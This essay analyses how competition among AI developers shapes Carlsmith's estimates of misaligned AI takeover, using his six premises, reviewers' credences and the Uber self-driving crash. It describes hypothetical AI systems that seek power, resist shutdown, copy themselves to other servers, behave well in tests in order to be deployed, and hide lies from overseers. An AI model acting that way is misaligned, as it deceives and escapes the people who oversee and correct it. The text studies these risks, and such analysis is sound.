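# Competitive pressure to deploy AI inside estimates of misaligned takeover

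## What is a takeover probability, and what makes a risk structural?

A takeover estimate is a published probability that misaligned AI systems will permanently take power from nearly all humans, either by some date or under stated conditions. Misaligned systems have aims that differ from the ones their developers intended. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a long study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives one of the most detailed estimates. It put the chance of such a takeover by 2070 at about 5%, and Carlsmith raised this to more than 10% in 2022.

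An estimate of the probability of misaligned takeover may include a forecast of how rival companies behave, as well as forecasts of how AI systems learn, what objectives they acquire, and whether engineers can tell what those objectives are. For a takeover to happen, somebody has to deploy a misaligned system or let it escape, and a company's decision to release a product can depend on what other companies are about to release. Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to start using risky systems, followed by "pressure on others to do the same, or get left behind". A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much the forecast of rivals' behavior contributes to it.

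### How a chain of premises becomes one number

These figures are subjective probabilities, or credences, which express how confident a person is that a takeover will happen. They are not frequencies, because there are no past takeovers to count. Someone with a credence of 10% thinks a takeover is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Two careful people can hold different credences without either making an arithmetic error. Carlsmith warns that the premises behind the 2021 estimate are too loosely worded for a prediction market.

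A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that something else is true. The usual notation for "the probability of B, given A" is P(B | A). To get the probability that several things all happen, one multiplies along a chain:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here is an example with invented numbers. An estimator gives a 50% chance that developers will be able to build a dangerous system by a certain date. If they can, there is a 40% chance that somebody deploys it. If somebody does, there is a 50% chance that nobody manages to stop it. The chance of takeover is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%.

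The 40% chance of deployment is a weighted average over two scenarios. Suppose the estimator thinks it 75% likely that rivals will be racing when the system arrives, and 25% likely that an agreement will be holding them to a slower pace. If the chance of deployment is 50% in a race and 10% under the agreement, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 40%.

| Assumption about rivals | Chance of deployment | Chance of takeover |
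|---|---|---|
| They are racing | 50% | 12.5% |
| An agreement slows them | 10% | 2.5% |
| Unsure, but 3 to 1 for racing | 40% | 10% |

Two people who agree on every technical question could therefore publish any estimate from 2.5% to 12.5%, depending on their view of the politics. The race could matter even more than this example suggests, because the example assumes it affects only deployment. A real race might also bring dangerous systems sooner and make them harder to stop.

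These chains can mislead in known ways, several of which Carlsmith lists. People find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. In the example, learning that somebody had deployed the dangerous system would raise the chance that a race was on from 75% to about 94%. An estimator who believes that races also weaken attempts to stop a system should account for that higher chance in the last step, but may forget to. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which matters more as premises are added. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to only 35%. Takeover might also happen by a route that the premises leave out, in which case the product is too low. Estimating the conclusion directly isn't obviously better, since it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

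### The terms

Carlsmith's argument is about APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, like scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. Its model of the world is accurate enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, doesn't qualify because it planned its moves but had no model of anything beyond the board.

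PS stands for power-seeking. A system is PS-misaligned if, in some circumstances, it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend because of problems with its objectives. A trading program that resists shutdown so that it can go on trading is PS-misaligned, while one that loses money by misjudging a share price is just incompetent. Carlsmith calls a system practically PS-misaligned if it would meet those circumstances in actual use. Whether it would depends partly on its owners, who can limit what it can reach and do, and who may be more or less patient about keeping those limits.

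A system is deployed when it leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world, even if people carry out its instructions. Correction means noticing misaligned power-seeking after deployment and stopping it. This might be easy, as when a laboratory spots a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of making a system aligned. If the safe version of a product takes six months longer, the tax is those six months, and a company with a rival close behind may also lose customers.

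Carlsmith counts a system's power-seeking as "unintended" even if its developer thought it quite likely and released the system anyway, while conceding that this classification "isn't particularly principled". The same estimate can therefore include both developers knowingly taking the risk under pressure from rivals and honest engineering failures.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

For some years, writers on AI risk commonly divided it into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early definition of accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems", for instance because the designers specified the wrong objective. Misuse means people using AI to do harm, such as by faking videos or automating phishing. Under this division, a takeover by misaligned systems looks like a very large accident.

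Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits, although the chain is often much longer. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, whose trains ran as designed. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, and on one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on and widen the First World War.

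Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI might change the structure within which people make decisions. For example, better tracking of missiles and submarines could make a state fear for its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and so tempt it to strike early in a crisis. A war that began this way need not involve any AI system in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask how existing structures, such as markets, careers and relations between states, lead people to take risks with AI, including risks that later look like plain accidents. Takeover estimates depend mainly on how these existing structures put pressure on developers. But the two effects can reinforce each other, because if AI makes a contest look winner-take-all, the pressure on everyone in it grows.

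### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental self-driving system hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had deliberately turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

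Much of the evidence about motives comes from the press. Seven current and former employees, whom Business Insider interviewed while also reviewing internal emails, alleged that senior leaders were preoccupied with giving the chief executive a pleasant demonstration ride, despite many safety warnings. Uber was also far behind its competitors. According to Business Insider, its cars had difficulty reaching 13 miles per intervention by the backup driver, while Waymo had reported more than 5,500 and General Motors more than 1,200. Uber had cut the backup drivers from two per car to one, which doubled the miles that a pair of drivers could log. The cut also led one driver to send the head of the unit a worried email, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

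The official investigation, published nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, complicates their account. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The software could recognise a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary findings that the system registered the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake in that situation and to rely on the human operator, who was looking down towards her phone. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic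 brakes.

The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and weak oversight by the state of Arizona, but not rivals or the chief executive.

There was a real technical failure, because the car detected an object but did not recognise it as a person. A narrower structural explanation still holds, since faulty perception is to be expected in a test vehicle and Uber had removed the safeguards that might have compensated for it. Career and market pressure plausibly led to the removal, but the evidence for this is what insiders told reporters.

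*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar but broader argument, that organisations building AI face the same dynamics that preceded the Three Mile Island reactor accident, the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. "Normalization of deviance" is the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety standards as normal. But all three cases ended in disaster, so the comparison can show how organisations drift towards failure but not how many others, under similar pressure, avoid it.

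### What if one actor had behaved differently?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider a risk structural if the danger would stay much the same when a single agent changed its behaviour. They compare such a risk to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

The test gives different results for the operator and for Uber in the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also described the operator's long distraction as typical of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and replacing her with another operator would not have solved that problem. Uber could reduce the risk without any decision by Waymo, and it did so after the crash by making Volvo's automatic brakes available again.

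A takeover would be different because it would harm everyone, no matter whose system caused it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that takes over. The combined risk is 41%. If one of them stops development, the risk falls only to 34%, and it falls less if the other four rush to win that developer's customers. If only one developer could build such a system, stopping would remove the risk. How structural the risk is therefore depends on how many other developers could release such a system, and how soon.

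Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, have since built the test into a newer classification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means that the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, whereas in a mistake the system does not know that harm will follow. Structural risks arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. A takeover could belong under both misalignment and structural risks if a second developer was about to release an equally misaligned system, and Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap. They leave structural risks out of their technical plan because an AI developer can do less about them, but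 they warn that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, the Uber crash has structural causes and is also partly an accident, though critics object to calling a known trade-off an "accident". If structure is a perspective, it may make no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed, and the answer is a number, at least in principle.

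### Demand, rivalry and the lack of an agreement

Writers on AI often use "competition" for three things that can exist separately.

Commercial demand is the simplest incentive to deploy AI. People will pay for systems that plan and act well, even if there is only one seller. Carlsmith treats this usefulness as the strongest reason to expect APS systems, and discusses competition separately. Demand can be dangerous even without competition, because the seller keeps the profit while other people bear most of the harm from a failure.

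A developer with rivals can fall behind by waiting, so it may skip an extra year of testing that it would otherwise have done. But rivalry doesn't always undermine safety. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of the pharmaceutical industry, where being first is valuable but there is no race to the bottom, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep standards up.

That leaves the lack of an enforceable agreement. In Arizona, a legislature or an agency could have set binding rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stress that no comparable authority exists between countries. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. A government in that position may want every country to show restraint but still be unwilling to do so alone.

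The distinction affects how to interpret any estimate that assumes a slower, coordinated pace. A verified agreement would supply the missing enforcement and remove much of the penalty for waiting, but customers would want the product as much as before. A monopoly would end the rivalry without an agreement, but it would let one company decide how much risk everyone else bears.

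## Where does competition enter Carlsmith's six premises?

Carlsmith builds the 2021 estimate from six premises and gives each a credence that assumes the earlier ones are true. One can therefore ask how much each credence depends on what people and institutions do, and whether rivalry is involved. The table lists the premises in shortened form, with labels.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | What it depends on besides the technology |
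|---|---|---|
| **Timelines:** it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | How much people invest in AI |
| **Incentives:** there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Which tasks people want done |
| **Alignment difficulty:** it is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than ones that would not be, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | What decision-makers find attractive |
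| **High-impact failure:** some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | How careful the least careful developers are, and whether states coordinate |
| **Disempowerment:** this power-seeking grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | Whether people can agree on a correction and bear its cost |
| **Catastrophe:** the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | A judgement about value |

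An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that humanity could realistically reach. Multiplying the credences gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that break one of the premises, such as one by a system that nobody found attractive to deploy but that got out anyway. The total leaves out catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking, and other reviewers have put very different numbers on the same premises.

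Carlsmith is unsure of the figure. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

When Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he did not say which credences he had changed. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the increase, because even if the timelines premise were certain, the other five credences would multiply to only 7.9%. He must also have raised his credence in a later premise or allowed more for takeovers that the six premises don't cover.

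In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. This figure has no end date or breakdown by premise, so it is hard to compare with the earlier ones, but it suggests that he had not become more optimistic.

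### Demand without rivals

The 65% for timelines draws on forecasts by Carlsmith's colleagues, surveys of experts and a public forecasting site. Competition may affect even this estimate, because one of the forecasts extrapolates from machine learning trends that partly reflect what companies have spent to get ahead of one another. But 2070 was almost 50 years away when Carlsmith wrote, so a race that brought APS systems forward by five or ten years would not greatly change the chance of seeing them by then, though it could leave much less time for safety work.

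Carlsmith's 80% for the incentives premise rests mainly on the usefulness of APS systems rather than on rivalry. Running a company, designing an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions by their likely effects in a complicated world, and a system that cannot do this cannot do a lot of valuable work.

Carlsmith also uses "incentives" more broadly than most people would. If customers will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might create APS systems because the most efficient training methods happen to produce them, or because any sufficiently sophisticated system develops planning, whether or not anyone wants it to. He gives these possibilities less weight than the usefulness of APS systems.

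Carlsmith's 20% chance that the premise is false also comes mainly from doubts about usefulness. People have often wrongly predicted that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task. Collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without forming a system that plans and understands its situation.

A system made of specialised parts can still be an APS system. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company automates its long-term strategy with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together the programs pursue earnings, even if none of them does so alone. People could keep some of the jobs as a check, but they become a bottleneck as the programs get faster. This gives the company a reason to remove them even if it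 has no competitors, and competition strengthens that reason.

Some of the usefulness depends on competition. Military planning and advice on how to win a senate race are valuable largely because there are opponents to beat, while a cure for cancer is worth having whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith does not separate these two kinds of demand, but there is enough of the second that the 80% estimate would probably hold without rivals.

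### "Superficially attractive to deploy"

The alignment premise is partly technical, since it concerns how hard it is to give a system the right objectives. But it compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy", and how attractive a system is depends on who is deciding whether to deploy it and what they stand to lose by waiting.

Suppose a system has passed most of its tests but has twice tried to copy itself to another server. A developer with no rivals and strict regulators might find it unattractive to deploy and go back to work on it. A developer that expects a competitor to launch next month might find the same system attractive enough. If most developers are in the second position, more misaligned systems count as attractive to deploy, and the premise is more likely to be true.

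Competition can also make practical alignment harder to achieve. Developers could pursue it without perfect objectives by building systems that are good at only one kind of task, giving them short-term goals, or keeping them away from the internet and bank accounts. Carlsmith thinks such restrictions might well work, but he expects pressure against all of them. Strategies that limit what a system can do risk becoming obsolete as other people's systems improve. People also have long-term projects and will want systems with long-term goals to run them. A technically sound restriction may therefore fail because a less restricted product sells better.

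Carlsmith's 40% reflects considerable doubt about all this. He expects full alignment, in which a system would not seek power under any physically possible conditions, to be very difficult. Practical alignment is harder to judge. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and ordinary tests should catch many problems. Regulation, liability and fear for their own safety would also make people less willing to deploy a system they doubted.

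Restatements of the argument can omit this part. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, condenses the case into four stages: capable systems arrive, some develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power, and humanity loses control. This summary has no separate step for incentives or the decision to deploy, which makes sense for a review of the evidence on misalignment and power-seeking. But Hadshar does consider that decision when discussing wrongly specified goals, which could cause large-scale harm only if they were subtle enough that people still deployed the systems where the stakes were high.

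### The decision to deploy

Why would anyone deploy a system that is going to seek power? Carlsmith's answer starts from what the decision-makers believe. They have some probability that the system is misaligned, and they weigh the benefits and costs of deploying it if it is and if it isn't. He sets this out as a diagram, without supposing that anyone really calculates this way. In symbols, they deploy when

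(1 − p) × B + p × (b − C) > W

Here p is the probability they assign to the system being practically PS-misaligned. B is the benefit to them if it is not, and b is what they would still gain if it is, because a misaligned system could earn money or cure diseases for some time before it did any harm. C is the harm its misbehaviour would do to them, and W is the value of the best alternative, such as another year of testing.

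In an invented example, deploying an aligned system is worth 10 to a developer, deploying a misaligned one is worth −90, and waiting a year is worth 5. The developer will deploy if p, the probability that the system is misaligned, is below 5%. If a rival will take the market during that year, waiting is worth nothing, and the developer will deploy the same system if p is below 10%, which is double the risk it would accept without the rival.

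Carlsmith lists seven benefits that might attract decision-makers, and only two explicitly concern rivals: keeping up with a competitor and stopping somebody else from deploying a similar system first. The other five are profit, power, solving social problems, prestige, and the thrill of scientific progress, all of which a developer could want without having a rival.

Decision-makers also have strong reasons not to deploy unreliable AI. Unreliable products, such as a cleaning robot that kills cats, are hard to sell. Carlsmith also cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company roughly $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Decision-makers may fear lawsuits and regulators, or care about the public. If a failure could be large enough to kill them and their families, they have a selfish reason for caution too. This differs importantly from climate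 change, where individual polluters suffer little from their own emissions, and only much later.

Carlsmith then identifies four factors that could make such decisions worse. He discusses externalities and competition together, although they work differently. An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person deciding. The formula leaves out such harms, so even a monopolist may accept more risk than society should. Each deployment may also add only a little risk, so that every decision looks tolerable while the total risk keeps growing.

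Competition enters through its effect on the value of waiting. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which one developer takes more risk to stay ahead, its rivals do the same, and the first developer must then take even more risk or drop out. He does not build a formal model of a race and is wary of existing ones, writing that "abstract, game-theoretical models are one thing" and political reality is quite another. An advantage to the winner is not enough to cause a race to the bottom, as the pharmaceutical industry shows.

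The number of developers matters even if none of them is racing. The more developers are deciding whether to deploy, the more likely it is that at least one is reckless or overconfident. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value. Similarly, the first developer to deploy may be the one who most underestimated the danger.

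Careful developers can then lower their standards, perhaps telling themselves that their system is at least safer than what a competitor would release, or they can hold out, and the most powerful systems may end up with the least careful people. Carlsmith notes that this tendency has limits, because responsible organisations often have better access to money and talent.

The two remaining risk factors are usefulness and deception, and neither depends on rivals.

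### The engineered chimpanzees

Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain how an AI's usefulness can tempt people to deploy it. In the analogy, scientists create a species of chimpanzee much more intelligent than humans, keep the animals in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise excellent military, political and business strategies. They don't care about helping people, though, and would seize power in some circumstances if it got them more food and entertainment.

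Then a new pandemic begins. The chimpanzees could design a vaccine quickly, and there is strong pressure to let them. Other people want help winning an election or making a billion dollars. Each use gives the chimpanzees a little more influence outside the laboratory. They may have been cooperating sincerely at first, but eventually some of them stand to gain from taking power.

Rivalry adds to the pressure to use the chimpanzees, since politicians and companies that refuse their help lose to those that accept it. But the pandemic alone would create a strong case for using them, even if a single world government owned them all. An agreement between rival laboratories would remove the fear of falling behind, though patients would still need treatment.

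The analogy may exaggerate the danger, because the scientists in the story are working with minds whose motives are already known and unhelpful, whereas an AI developer has some influence over its system's goals. The story is therefore better evidence of how tempting it is to use a dangerous system than of how likely developers are to build one.

### Knowing, mistaken and deceived developers

The chimpanzees' owners know roughly what they are dealing with. AI developers may not, and Carlsmith's premises cover them either way.

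In a knowing deployment, the developer thinks there is a substantial chance that the system will seek power, and releases it anyway. The developer may expect the harm to be small or easy to contain, or may accept a real risk of disaster, as people have often done for the sake of national strength, an ideology or even scientific discovery. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point all reasonably careful developers will know that existing systems are prone to misaligned power-seeking in realistic circumstances, but some people will use them anyway.

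In a mistaken deployment, the developer has tested the system honestly and believes it is safe. The system may have behaved well in every test, but it then meets conditions the tests did not cover, perhaps because the world has changed or because the system has learned something new while in use.

A deceived developer has a different problem, because the system has been trying to pass the tests. Deployment would give it more influence, so a system with long-term goals has a reason to behave well until then. Carlsmith isn't sure how common this would be. The system would need to care about the future, expect enough benefit from deployment, and escape detection by people looking for this behaviour.

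Deployment clearly needs some outside pressure or reward to explain it only when the developer knows the risk, and competition is the obvious candidate. Even then, profit might be enough if most of the harm would fall on other people. A monopolist could be mistaken or deceived just as easily as a company in a race. If the system in the invented example above is certain to seek power but has convinced its developer that the chance is 1%, the developer deploys it whether or not there is a rival.

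The distinction is less clear in practice because competition also affects beliefs. The accuracy of a developer's p depends partly on how much effort it has put into testing. A company in a hurry may test for two months instead of twelve and make an honest mistake that longer testing would have prevented. Competition has then contributed to the mistake, even though nobody knowingly took a large risk at release.

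An agreement to slow down would therefore prevent the mistake if another ten months of testing would reveal the problem. But if the system can recognise tests and adjust its behaviour, ten more months of the same tests may achieve very little. Carlsmith thinks developers may learn much less from good test results than they would like, unless they also come to understand the system's objectives. The extra time would then have to go into research on understanding and controlling those objectives.

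Carlsmith does not say how much of his 40% comes from each kind of deployment. When he sums up the deployment risk, he mentions both the growing number of developers with different incentives and systems that appear to behave well in testing. He puts more emphasis on rivals in his later writing. In the 2025 essay, he argues that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The only viable justification, in his view, is that someone else may build it anyway.

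That claim is about good reasons, and companies can act on bad ones, but it implies that a careful, well-informed developer without rivals would wait. If he is right, anyone who goes ahead must have rivals, underestimate the danger, or care too little about it. He adds that some developers seem likely to continue regardless of what others do, which is why he doesn't think Anthropic should simply shut down on its own.

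### After deployment

The high-impact failure premise requires at least $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gives it 65%, assuming that strong incentives exist and that attractive misaligned systems are much easier to build than safe ones. Under those assumptions, somebody is probably tempted to deploy such a system, so the remaining question is whether people will resist the temptation or limit the damage.

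The 35% for a better outcome depends largely on how people react. Carlsmith expects what he calls warning shots, in which people catch a weaker system lying to them or breaking out of a test environment. Large losses would also bring in regulators, insurers and angry customers. But he thinks counting on warnings is too optimistic, for reasons that are only partly political. People may recognise a problem and be unable to solve it. If they punish a system for lying, they may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows.

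The political reason is that some developers may go ahead despite the warnings. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination here, and his remark about developers who must follow or "get left behind" belongs to this premise. This credence depends more directly on rivalry than the other five do.

Carlsmith cites climate change as a precedent. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. Emissions were still a serious and growing problem when he wrote. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to whoever caused it. Both differences should make it easier to get people to act. But climate policy has had decades to catch up, and a fast-moving technology might not allow that.

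Disempowerment, the fifth premise, is a much larger step than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gives it 40% because frightened societies can do things that would otherwise seem impossible, such as recalling products, banning whole classes of system or signing treaties. He points out that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, that fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely left human cloning alone. These cases show that countries sometimes give up a useful technology, though none of these technologies was resisting the attempt.

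Competition returns at this stage through the alignment tax. A bank might use AI to defend itself against misaligned systems. If aligned AI is slower or less capable, the bank is at a disadvantage against both the attackers and other banks that use cheaper, riskier systems. An agreement requiring every bank to use aligned AI would remove the disadvantage against other banks but not against the attackers, because the agreement would not constrain the misaligned systems. Alignment methods that reduced the tax would help with both.

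Correction can also fail for reasons mostly unrelated to competition. A misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment and seek power only once it was likely to succeed. AI capabilities might also improve too quickly for people to learn from earlier failures. A race could contribute to that speed, but so could a single company using AI systems to automate its AI research.

Carlsmith gives the catastrophe premise 95%, and it does not involve competition. It is about whether a future controlled by such systems would be nearly worthless compared with what humanity might have achieved, and Carlsmith says he has not thought about it very much.

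### A hidden 15%

An appendix to the 2021 study contains a shorter version of the argument, from which readers can work out a credence that Carlsmith never states. This version skips the incentives premise and goes straight from the possibility of APS systems to the difficulty of aligning them. Carlsmith gives the alignment premise 35% here instead of 40%. He explains in a note that without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to be attractive enough to deploy.

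The 35% must be an average over worlds with strong incentives and worlds without them. He gives strong incentives 80%, and in that case the alignment premise has a credence of 40%. Call the credence in the other case x. Then

0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x

0.03 = 0.20 × x

x = 0.15

Carlsmith's numbers imply that, without strong incentives to build APS systems, there is a 15% chance that attractive but misaligned systems are much easier to build than safe ones. With strong incentives, the chance is 40%. His estimate for this premise therefore depends on how much people want the systems, even though the premise seems to be about engineering.

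This result is fragile because the case without incentives has a weight of only 20%, so any error in the 35% becomes an error five times as large in x. If he had written 33%, x would be 5%, and at 37% it would be 25%. He could have meant either if he was rounding to the nearest five percentage points.

Another line of the appendix shows that his rounding is this coarse. In the six-premise version, the last three credences multiply to 24.7%, but the shorter version replaces them with a single 20%. Incentives are strong in about 91% of the cases where the alignment premise holds (0.32 out of 0.35), so these cases alone should contribute 0.91 × 24.7%, or nearly 23%. To bring the average down to 20%, the chance of catastrophe in the remaining cases would have to be negative. Carlsmith tried to keep his numbers consistent and warned that small differences were noise, so this mismatch is not a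 serious fault. But an error of two or three points can move x anywhere from almost zero to about 30%.

The 15% is also not directly about racing. "Incentives" has the broad meaning illustrated by the flammable tables, so the calculation compares a world where people want APS systems, or where such systems arise naturally, with a world where neither is true. A treaty between AI companies would not change the first world into the second.

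One would need two sets of Carlsmith's credences for the alignment, high-impact failure and disempowerment premises to estimate the effect of rivalry, one set under race conditions and one under coordinated conditions. He has not published these. In his more recent *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats "capability restraint", meaning efforts to slow or halt the development of more powerful AI, as a separate factor from progress on safety and the evaluation of risk. In the 2021 argument, restraint has no premise of its own and affects several of the credences at once.

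Because the credences are multiplied together, competition could have a large effect on the total even if no single credence moved very far. For illustration, if a verified agreement cut each of the three by a quarter, to 30%, 49% and 30%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.2%. If an unusually fierce race instead raised each by a quarter, the total would be 10%.

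## What do the disagreements among reviewers and forecasters reveal?

Other people have assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. When two of them reach different overall estimates, readers can check which premises they disagree about and whether those premises depend on what companies and governments do. Most of these probabilities come from two exercises.

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of the 2021 study and assign a probability to each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, with replies to many of them, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. A software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist reviewed the draft anonymously.

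For the second, the forecasting company Good Judgment put almost the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. They answered alone at first, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own judgments. Everyone could make final changes in May 2023. Open Philanthropy funded this exercise too, and Carlsmith discussed the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

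### The reviewers' numbers

Three of the written reviews are especially useful here. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, wrote *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, answered the same questions. The table also includes the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, and the anonymous engineer.

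| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
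| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares's total comes from a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. He chose the six numbers in the table quickly, as a check.

Reviewers can reach similar totals for different reasons. Aschenbrenner's and Garfinkel's overall probabilities are both roughly a tenth of Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner accepts three of Carlsmith's credences unchanged, but gives lower ones to the premises that APS systems will arrive by 2070, that people would fail to stop them, and that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. Garfinkel's lower credences for timelines and alignment difficulty reduce the total by a factor of 5.8, while all the later premises together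 reduce it by only a factor of 2.2.

Garfinkel has technical reasons for doubting that alignment will be difficult. If people consistently penalise violence and coercion while training a personal assistant, he does not see why they would end up with something that tries to conquer the world. He thinks it is still an open question where AI falls between planes, which crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, and trousers, which nobody has to work hard to stop from exploding. Carlsmith worries mainly about a deceptive system, because training would reward its scheming along with its good behaviour.

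Carlsmith's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed Garfinkel's views more than any other part of the study. He says the chimpanzee analogy also moved him a bit. So he took the deployment problem seriously, even though he gave only a 15% chance that the alignment premise, which includes it, was true.

### The engineer's 10%

The anonymous engineer thinks alignment difficulty is twice as likely as Carlsmith does, but gives a total less than half as large:

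0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.023

The engineer's total is low mainly because they give high-impact failure a probability of only 10%. With Carlsmith's 65% instead, and no other changes, the total would rise to about 15%, nearly three times Carlsmith's own estimate.

The engineer expects warning shots and feedback from smaller problems to prevent serious failures, and considers climate change a misleading precedent because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. An agreement among a few developers should therefore be easier to reach and check than one that covers every power station and car.

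The point about warnings is only partly institutional. Developers have to respond to warnings, but a deceptive system may not give them any. The difference between 2% and 15% therefore reflects a technical judgement about how visible early misbehaviour will be, as well as the value of good institutions.

The engineer next gives a 90% chance that humanity will lose control if misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage. On this view, institutions can still help, but only if they act early.

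### Expecting a bad response

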